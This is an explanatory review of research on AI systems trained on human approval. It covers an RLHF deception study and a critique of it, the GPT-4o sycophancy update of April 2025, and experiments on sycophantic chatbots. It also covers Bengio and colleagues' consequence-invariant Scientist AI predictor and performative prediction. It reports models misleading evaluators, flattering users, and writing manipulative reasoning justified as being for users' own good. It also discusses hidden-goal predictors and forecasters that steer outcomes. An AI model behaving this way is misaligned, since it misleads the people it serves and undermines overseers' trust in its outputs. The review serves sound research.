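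Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages instead of shortened ones, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model learned so little, but do not by themselves explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two settings, and about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

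A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs short and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents, and they still regard the deception as unintended.

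The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the training was not the ordinary pipeline that the paper had presented, so the result should not be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It applies better to the narrower case where neither the model nor its reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and training can reward only persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that the study measured how strongly training on paid annotators' feedback leads models to do this, and they point out that training on user feedback had already done so in a deployed product.

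### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That product was ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 its developer, OpenAI, began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, and finished the next day. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, and also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

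The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

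After shaping the model's training, people's approval also acted as an outer loop by helping decide whether the new model would replace the old one. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive ratings.

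Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update at once and has published no figures that separate the effects of the changes it described, it's unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. The episode is strong evidence that approval-based training and selection can go wrong in a real product, but weaker evidence about the exact cause.

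OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch and give more weight to testers' impressions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help when users come to regret flattery, but a user who has grown dependent on reassurance may remain satisfied for a long time.

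### What agreeable answers do to people

The GPT-4o account describes a model's behaviour but little of its effect on users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both. They tested how often 11 publicly used models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of these cases. For statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' rate was 47 per cent.

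In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, some participants received responses that affirmed their behaviour in a conflict and others received responses that disapproved of it. Two experiments used imagined conflicts, and in the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. In the third experiment, people whose chatbot affirmed their behaviour rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger for imagined conflicts, at 43 to 62 per cent for feeling in the right and 21 to 28 per cent for willingness to repair. Neither telling participants that an AI had written the response nor making its style more neutral weakened these effects.

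Participants also rated the agreeable responses 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would reward the responses that had made people surer of themselves. The study doesn't show that people gave higher ratings because their view of the conflict had changed. They may have liked being agreed with and separately become surer of themselves.

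Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral responses as approval. The difference between the two groups therefore combines the effects of agreement and criticism, whereas the definition of influence compares a policy with doing nothing. The study measured beliefs and stated intentions after one exchange, so nobody knows whether these lasted. The participants all lived in one country, and most of the models tested have since been replaced.

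Ratings from outside the laboratory point the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It compares all rated conversations with those that showed moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting her beliefs or her judgement of what matters to her. Users rated the second group favourably across subjects, at least in the short term. The ratings come only from people who chose to give one, and "potential" does not mean that harm followed. But OpenAI added ratings of this kind to its training, and these results give reason to doubt that users would mark down a chatbot that was bad for them.

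### Recommender systems

Recommenders have been learning from approval, in the form of clicks and watch time, for longer than chatbots have, but the evidence that they change what people want is mostly simulated. Williams and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as empirical demonstrations of the incentive in recommenders, but both studies used simulated users. In the first, as in the simulated recommender of Krueger and colleagues, the researchers wrote the rules by which users' interests shift, then observed the effect of training. Simulated users' preferences can be measured directly, so the simulations do show preferences changing. They establish that a learning algorithm can find and exploit such shifts if people's interests change roughly as the rules specify, but they don't establish that people's interests change that way.

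On a real platform, the developer sees only behaviour. If Ines clicks on more dessert videos in March than in January, the recommender may have learned a taste she always had, given her a new one, or simply shown her more dessert videos. Estimating her preferences from her clicks, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users, would not by itself show which explanation is right, because the estimate assumes a link between preferences and clicks.

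A convincing study of real users would randomly assign them different recommenders and survey them outside the platform about their interests, before and some time after. Cheng and colleagues came closer to this with chatbots than the recommender simulations do, because they assigned people at random and asked them directly about their judgements. But they asked only once, and about a single conflict.

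### Steering people, or phrases that score well

A chatbot that tells Ines she deserves a treat may have learned that this sentence changes her mind about dessert, or only that tired people, most of whom had already decided to have dessert, give it a thumbs-up. Training would reward the sentence in either case, and the records would look the same. Much of the evidence fits the second, simpler explanation. The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe doesn't require any change in the user, and the therapy-talk users already wanted encouragement. Even the targeting of the susceptible 2 per cent could come from a learned association between a kind of profile and a kind of reply.

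The action-advice setting is the best candidate for steering, since the chatbot got more reward when the simulated user acted on its advice. But another language model estimated how likely the user was to act, and the chatbot may have found wordings that raised that estimate without representing anything about the user.

Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning their models wrote before replying. It often showed a willingness to manipulate users, nearly always with the excuse that this was for the users' own good. The researchers do not conclude that the models intended to manipulate users, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer.

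The theory of changing preferences makes the more distinctive prediction that a system will accept a bad first step if it can earn more from the person the user becomes, as Bob's recommender does. None of the studies described here found a trained language model giving up approval now to get more later from a user it has changed. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change it, so the result is weak evidence either way.

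One way to separate the explanations would be to train on users who like some phrases that don't change them, and who become easier to satisfy after hearing others that they don't like at first. The result would affect the choice of fix. A penalty on agreement may be enough for a model that has learned agreeable phrases, but a model that gains from the change itself could find another way to bring it about. When the judge removed lies about bookings, the booking model began discouraging users instead. This looks like a model finding another way, but selecting whichever replies passed the judge and pleased the user would also have produced it.

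## Why a predictor trained on fixed data has no stake in outcomes

The chatbots trained on approval learned from people who had already read their replies, so a reply that changed someone's rating could raise the score. The Scientist AI predictor, which Bengio and colleagues propose as a predictor without goals, does not learn from its readers' reactions within a single training run. Its developers collect the data beforehand, do not change it during training, and train the predictor to match what the data supports. They would train Ines's forecaster on her records up to the end of December, so nothing she did after reading its January forecast could affect that training.

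### From messages to records

The first stage of the pipeline, contextualization, turns sources into two kinds of records. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, and where and when. The pipeline treats ordinary text as communication acts by default. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, while one trained on attributed records would learn more about the people who make it.

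Ines's till receipts are factual observations, but her message that she has given up chocolate is a communication act, so the predictor also has to estimate whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor's explanations of any record that reports a claim to include the truth of that claim as an unobserved variable. A second model, the Explainer, proposes the unobserved statements, and the predictor assigns them probabilities.

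Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Ines has given up chocolate". She would write the message with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the message raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Then a receipt shows a chocolate bar. Her husband also shops, so such a receipt has a probability of 0.2 even if she has given up chocolate, and 0.8 if she hasn't. The estimate falls to about 0.43.

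Bengio and colleagues also want to train the predictor from a random starting point, because a language model trained on ordinary text may already have learned to imitate human drives. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, even a perfect copy of a human scientist would be the wrong target, because it would have its own goals and might flatter people.

This argument depends on the predictor learning to read "x is true" as meaning that x is true, not that people usually say x. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact about the world can explain many records. For example, if Ines has given up chocolate, that explains her messages, her receipts and her doctor's notes. They call this expectation an assumption and propose testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim.

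### An objective with one minimum

Let Dₙ be the fixed set of n records, P₀ the prior and Pₙ the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on Dₙ. Training minimises an objective J that must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

J therefore measures how far a predictor is from the posterior across all the questions it can receive. The paper states the condition J must meet but doesn't commit to one formula. For a finite set of questions, the sum of squared differences from the posterior would meet the condition, although nobody could compute it because the exact posterior is unavailable. The prior and the records determine the best predictor before training begins, and neither includes a preference about how Ines's diet turns out.

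The posterior is unique unless a question assumes something with probability zero. In that case it is zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. For example, someone might ask how likely Ines is to finish the month, given that she both ate and did not eat dessert on Monday. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues worried that a predictor with a hidden goal could use this freedom to choose answers for their effects. They suggest a guardrail that rejects questions whose assumptions have zero or very low probability.

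### What training may use

Real training stops short of the objective's single minimum, so that minimum alone doesn't determine which forecaster training produces. Many imperfect forecasters are about equally far from the posterior, and some of them might discourage Ines while others encourage her. Consequence-invariant training therefore requires that no signal in the objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. For the diet forecaster, this gives the following rules.

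| Part of training | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Penalising a forecast for differing from what the records support | Penalising a forecast because Ines lost heart after reading it |
| Update rule | Adjusting the forecaster to fit the fixed records better | Adjusting it every month on what she ate after reading its forecast |
| Checkpoint selection | Keeping the version with the lowest error on the fixed records | Keeping the version whose households became easiest to predict, or healthiest |

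The rule applies even when the developer means well. Keeping whichever forecaster made people healthiest would select for influence, just as keeping the one that made them most predictable would.

The predictor may still learn about consequences. The developers can train it to answer "How likely is Ines to keep to her diet if she reads a forecast of 30 per cent?" and penalise it when its answer differs from the posterior. It could learn from this that gloomy forecasts discourage her. Its score would depend on how accurately it estimated this effect, not on whether anyone ever gave her a gloomy forecast.

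Bengio and colleagues describe one way to organise such training. They split the objective into two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first part fits the predictor's explanations to the records. The second fits its predictions about the future to those explanations. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing training adjustments. As a result, an error in a forecast about next summer can change how the predictor reasons forward from its picture of Ines, but not the picture itself. They have not yet shown that this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

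The scaffold may select which answers to release based on their consequences, but only by explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it may withhold a harmful answer, or choose the safest when several answers would each be accurate if announced.

### One gloomy forecast, scored twice

*Frozen data* is a training set that is fixed before deployment and never updated with the effects of the trained system's own answers. Bengio and colleagues build this into their model of the world by excluding any causal explanation in which the deployed system's answers influence the records in the training set Dₙ.

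Suppose Ines skipped dessert on 74 per cent of evenings in the records, and the developers are choosing between two forecasters. One always predicts a 0.74 chance that she skips dessert, and reading this doesn't change her behaviour. The other predicts a 0.1 chance, which discourages her so much that she skips dessert on only 10 per cent of evenings. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error, so lower is better.

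| Forecaster | Scored on what Ines does after reading it | Scored on the frozen records |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gloomy, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Scoring on frozen data would select the accurate forecaster instead of the gloomy one that live scoring would select. The gloomy forecaster would be just as discouraging if someone deployed it, but its effect on Ines can't improve its score on frozen data.

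Training Ines's household assistant on fixed data would not remove its incentive to influence her preferences. Suppose its developers train it only on old records from other households, which show that people come to prefer lasagne after eating it every evening for a week. An assistant with the real-time objective, which scores each dinner by the preferences Ines has that evening, would still learn to serve the week of lasagne, without ever having tried it, because its objective also counts the dinners that follow. A forecaster trained on the same records would learn the same fact about people's tastes and could report it, but the value of its objective would not depend on whether anyone then served the lasagne.

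An assistance-game agent could not work from frozen data alone, because it has to learn what Ines wants while looking after her. The forecaster has no stake in outcomes because its data is frozen and its objective contains no outcome, but this holds for only one training run. If the developers later add records of what Ines did after reading its forecasts, the next run will train on data that those forecasts have influenced.

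### Shuffling futures that the prior cannot tell apart

The rule about training signals concerns what developers put into their code. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical test that uses rearrangements of possible futures to check a predictor's answers.

Let Ω be the set of all possible worlds. A *shuffle* σ is a one-to-one rearrangement of Ω that keeps each world's past the same and does not change the prior probability of any event. For example, suppose that a clinic will toss a fair coin in June to assign Ines to one of two dietitians, Anna or Ben. One shuffle swaps each world where the coin lands heads with the world that differs only in that toss and what follows from it. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle σ and every question it can receive in both forms,

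Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σy is the statement that y turns into after the shuffle. A forecaster that thought Anna more likely than Ben would fail this test, since nothing in the past favours either.

The posterior always passes, and the proof is short. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and Dₙ) / P₀(σx and Dₙ)

The records in Dₙ are from the past, so the shuffle doesn't change them. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the shuffled version of "y and x and Dₙ", and the denominator is the prior probability of the shuffled version of "x and Dₙ". Shuffling an event never changes its prior probability, so the fraction equals P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ), which is Pₙ(y | x).

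Other predictors also meet the requirement, including a useless one that answers 0.5 to every question. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail it, because its mistakes are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to training. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled question. The objective must give Q and σQ the same score, and an update from σQ to σQ′ must be as probable as an update from Q to Q′.

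An objective that rewards outcomes breaks this requirement. Of two equally accurate predictors, one might make Anna's appointment more likely and the other Ben's. If the objective scores the first one better because its designer prefers Anna, the designer has distinguished between two futures that the prior treats the same. A shuffle that swaps Anna and Ben would then have to reverse the order of the scores, but an invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the shuffle.

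### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a position z on the number line, which starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor gives a probability that z will move right, and this prediction sets the actual probability. If it predicts 0.6, z moves right with probability 0.6. The predictor's influence is limited, so the actual probability always stays between 1/4 and 3/4.

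Accuracy alone does not prevent steering here, because every announcement within those limits becomes correct once the predictor makes it. A predictor could keep the walk near 3 without ever being wrong by announcing 3/4 whenever the walk is left of 3 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 3.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. Assume that the prior treats all possible announcements as equally probable. Then one shuffle swaps left and right throughout the future by flipping every random bit behind the steps and replacing every announcement q with 1 − q. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

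Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the pull to the right at position z. The equation then means that b(−z) = −b(z), so the pull is an odd function and is zero at 0. The predictor that aims for 3 has a pull of +1/4 at both 1 and −1, but the equation requires opposite signs there, so this predictor is not consequence-invariant.

The rule still permits some steering. A predictor that always pulls towards 0 satisfies it, because its pull is an odd function of the walk's position. Bengio and colleagues name this as a limit of the example. By the same equation, a predictor could pull towards 3 whenever the walk is right of 0 and towards −3 whenever it is left of 0, since this pull is also odd. It would usually keep the walk about three steps from where it began, but it could not control which side, because the tosses at 0 would be fair.

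In a variant, the positions form a ring, and a random offset added after deployment determines where the walk starts. A shuffle can then rotate the ring, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour any position.

Ines's diet has no such symmetry. If the records make it 70 per cent likely that she keeps to the diet until summer, no shuffle can swap keeping to it with giving up, because shuffles preserve probabilities given the past. A shuffle can still swap some individual futures in which she keeps to it for equally probable ones in which she doesn't. That is enough to detect an objective that rewards keeping to the diet, but it gives no simple rule for the forecaster's answers like the one for the walk. When the past settles an outcome, no shuffle can change it, so the property does not constrain predictions about it.

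The property's neutrality also depends on the prior's. If the prior were certain that the predictor would announce in the way that aims for 3, the left-right swap would no longer be a shuffle, and that way of announcing would satisfy the property. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection grows with the number of shuffles that the predictor's language of questions can express, which they have not analysed. The property is not a practical test of a finished system, because showing a violation requires finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events. Bengio and colleagues also leave open exactly how the formal property relates to the rule about training signals.

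### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even with no signal that favours influence, training could accidentally produce a harmful predictor. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. A designer names a harmful event H, such as Ines ending up in hospital because of her diet. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).) If the rise reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H, under the ideal posterior, by more than a second threshold, A_safe.

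They then sort predictors into bands with nearly equal values of J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. For every step t of training, the theorem states that

P(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

At any point in training, at most C_bad × R_shell of the probability in each band lies on dangerous predictors. The overall share is an average over bands, so it has the same bound. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training made them at most a thousand times more common, the bound would be one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

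The theorem is useful only if both quantities are small, and nobody can compute either one directly. The argument that R_shell is small is that causing harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where the harm requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

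That estimate is weakest in assuming that errors are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of predictors share a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise that constant reassurance can harm a vulnerable person. That one error could produce all 10,000 wrong judgements, and the dangerous fraction would be 10^−2. The paper's appendix acknowledges a similar problem, noting that the estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which J hardly changes. It partly addresses this by requiring that training give real weight to questions about harm, so that such a blind spot lowers the predictor's accuracy.

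The case that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if something it does respond to, such as the size of a predictor's errors, happened to correlate with danger. This argument is plausible, but the formal requirement is only that C_bad be finite, so C_bad could still be enormous. The theorem also compares the accurate networks that training finds with randomly initialised networks that happen to be accurate. This comparison is hard to check because random networks almost never have a low J, so it is hard to sample enough accurate ones.

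The guardrail also relies on the assumption that a system with a perfect predictor, one that used the exact posterior, would stay within A_safe over the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. Suppose each monthly forecast raises the log-odds of Ines's hospital stay by 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1, and the effects add up. Over five years the total is 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20, raising the risk from one in a thousand to about one in fifty. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a running risk budget to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which is wrong when people need the forecast to stay safe.

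The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result applies to the end of training but not to the imperfect predictors that come before it, and developers always deploy one of those.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. One is that a sufficiently capable system trained to reduce prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that training would reward this only if it used errors measured after deployment, which their rules forbid.

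This argument does not rule out a goal that arises without reward. A network might develop an *inner optimiser*, an internal process that pursues its own aim and gives accurate answers most of the time. This cannot happen at the exact minimum of J, where the predictor equals the posterior. Short of the minimum, the reply to this concern relies on dangerous predictors being rare, so it is only as strong as the case for a small R_shell.

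Another objection is that a predictor's answers may not express everything its network has computed. The proposed remedy is to make the predictor reason through explicit statements that people can inspect and whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial remedy, because some internal representations may have no equivalent in words.

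The posterior itself could also be a problem if one of the theories that best explain the data describes an agent with hidden aims. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that such a theory needs a longer description, and the prior halves its probability for each extra bit. Ten extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of 1,024, but ten independent records would cancel that reduction if the theory gave each one twice the probability that a rival theory did. Bengio and colleagues therefore also argue that computing an agent's plans would use up limited capacity and make the theory's other predictions worse. They say that the threat needs more research. Their 2026 paper adds that a posterior that gave substantial weight to such a theory would also assign high probability to the harm the agent does, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

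Bengio and colleagues would put searching, running experiments and using tools in the scaffold, where the goals are explicit. This responds to possible doubts that a passive predictor can compete with systems that do these things. A search might find a new study on sugar, for instance, which the predictor would use as context for a question. They warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the selection pressure they want to remove. To avoid this, developers would have to give up a widely used way of making models more capable.

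### What exists so far

In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said they were testing each component at increasing scale. In the safety paper that followed a few months later, Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could count against their main assumption. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by their value of J, and search each group for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it, since the search might have missed them. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data to compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models.

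In announcing the paper, LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself and assumes a guardrail that achieves safety partly by refusing to answer. LawZero acknowledges that its case rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built around the predictor.

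LawZero (2026) reported later in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate core components at scale. Writing in *AI Safety* in September, Lu and Bengio (2026) still presented consequence-invariant training and contextualised data as design requirements, and placed the predictor inside a larger system of access controls, independent checks and monitoring. None of these publications reports test results from a trained Scientist AI predictor.

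## Answers that change what they predict

Frozen data removes the forecaster's gain from discouraging Ines, but it does not determine which forecast to give her. Suppose confidence makes her careless, so that she would keep to her diet with probability 0.9 after reading a forecast of 0 and 0.4 after reading a forecast of 1. If the probability falls linearly in between, a forecast of 0.8 would make it 0.5. Such a forecast is a *performative prediction*, one that changes the probability of what it predicts when people act on it.

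The *reaction function* f gives the probability of the event after a probability p has been announced. For Ines it is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A *self-consistent answer* is an announced probability that is still correct after people have reacted to it, meaning f(p) = p. The only self-consistent answer for Ines is 0.6.

### One answer, several or none

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces social scientists' debate about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, separately, in work on election forecasts. They used a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that a public prediction can influence an outcome and still be correct.

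For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a continuous f has a self-consistent answer. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, where f(p) = p, and ends on or below it. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the value of p at that point is a self-consistent answer. If the absolute value of the slope also never exceeds some fixed number less than 1, as in Ines's case, there is only one such answer.

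If people react strongly enough to a forecast, several different forecasts can each be self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast, and in the example, publishing a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make that the actual probability of a run.

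If the reaction function has a jump, there may be no self-consistent answer. Suppose Ines relaxes whenever she reads a forecast of 50 per cent or more, and then keeps to her diet with probability 0.3. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, she makes an effort and keeps to it with probability 0.8. No forecast can then equal the probability that results from her reading it.

Perdomo's theorem covers even this case because the forecaster may randomise. Suppose it announces 50 per cent in 60 months out of 100 and slightly under 50 per cent in the other 40. Ines keeps to her diet in 30 per cent of the first group of months and 80 per cent of the second, or 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 of all months, so the forecasts look perfectly accurate to anyone who treats them as the same number. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently however people react, and that they will pass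 broad families of statistical checks, but no single forecast to Ines was right. His method also learns by announcing forecasts and observing what follows, and consequence-invariant training excludes that kind of feedback.

### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Heitzig gives the reaction function as

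f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

The three brackets make the added term zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts is accurate once people hear it. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable. If people heard it as "about three in four", the real chance would be 0.74, and correcting the forecast to 0.74 would lower the chance again. A small error around 0.1 or 0.9 shrinks with each correction.

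The founder's records cannot show which of these forecasts is the right one, because all of them are accurate. One way to choose would be to see which one scores best. A forecast p for an event that happens with probability p has an expected squared error of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. A forecaster scored on what happens to the startup therefore does better when failure or success is nearly certain than at 0.8, where the outcome is less certain, although it would be equally honest in all three cases.

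### The pull towards predictable futures

The forecaster can do better still by giving up self-consistency. Let R(q, p) be the expected squared error of a forecast p about a startup whose investors have read the forecast q:

R(q, p) = f(q)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(q))p²

*Performative Prediction* (2020), in which Perdomo and three co-authors brought the subject into machine learning, distinguishes two meanings of "best" that this formula shows. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would have been more accurate in the world that the first one produced, meaning that p minimises R(p, ·). For a fixed q the best p is f(q), so the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each forecast is judged in the world it produces, meaning that p minimises R(p, p). The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*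 (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other.

| Announced probability | Real probability afterwards | Expected squared error | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |

Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest errors. Both are overconfident by five points, but they score well because they push the startup closer to certain failure or certain success. Small changes to a self-consistent forecast can also lower the error. If the forecaster raises its forecast slightly from a self-consistent p, its expected error changes at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′ is the slope of f. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49 and the rate is positive, so a slightly lower forecast scores better. At 0.9 the rate is negative, so a slightly higher forecast does. The rate is zero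 only if p is exactly 1/2 or people do not react to small changes in the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues study *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome expects the best score from stating its true belief. They prove that when the outcome depends on the forecast through a reaction function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In simulations with the squared-error rule, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can build a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

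The choice of scoring rule can also determine the outcome. In the startup example, forecasts of 0 and 1 get the same squared error score. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is best at a forecast near 0.975, which gives the startup a 0.94 probability of success. The founder would do far better under the logarithmic rule, although that benefit would be incidental.

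*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives two reasons why people may act on a forecast that leads somewhere bad. Refusing to act on forecasts that look bad would favour predictable futures that look good to the people reading them, who may misjudge a complicated future. People may also bring about a future that looks bad to all of them if each gains by going along. A forecast that share prices will fall can cause a sell-off that makes it true, because each holder wants to sell before the others.

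This pull on a predictor corresponds to the incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy. Bob's recommender scored higher by making him easier to please, and a forecaster scored on outcomes does better by making the startup easier to predict. But Bob, once changed, at least rates his recommendations highly, whereas a predictable outcome may be one that nobody likes. The forecaster's score is the same whether the startup is almost sure to fail or almost sure to succeed. Another difference is that freezing the data removes the forecaster's gain but not the assistant's, because the assistant's objective still counts the dinners that follow.

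Even so, a predictor trained on fixed data may be asked a question that has three correct answers, and some process has to determine which one the founder reads.

### Is influence the problem, or choice?

Heitzig argues that nobody should try to remove the influence, because people consult a forecaster to be informed and so to act differently. He worries that the system has several correct answers to pick from. If its method of picking leaves it any discretion, a capable system could use that discretion to bring about outcomes it favours, such as more predictable ones. He therefore wants to remove the system's choice among correct answers.

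Others treat influence as a fault in itself. Oesterheld and colleagues say that an ideal system of this kind would not consider how to influence the world and that, failing this, it should choose good self-consistent answers over bad ones. One way to remove the influence is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, since the founder will read it.

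The two diagnoses differ on a gentler reaction function, f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p, whose only self-consistent answer is 0.1. Suppose the startup would have succeeded with probability 0.4 if the founder had never asked. An honest forecaster can only answer 0.1, yet doing so still cuts her chances by three-quarters. On Heitzig's account, the system has done nothing wrong, and the harm comes from how investors respond to an accurate forecast.

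At the other extreme, suppose that every announcement makes itself true, so that f(p) = p, as announcements between 1/4 and 3/4 did for the random walk. Someone who worries about hidden goals should worry far more about this case, even if the forecaster gives an answer that the founder likes. Heitzig seems to have the better target for that worry, since a system cannot steer if it has only one available answer, though having only one doesn't show that the answer is harmless.

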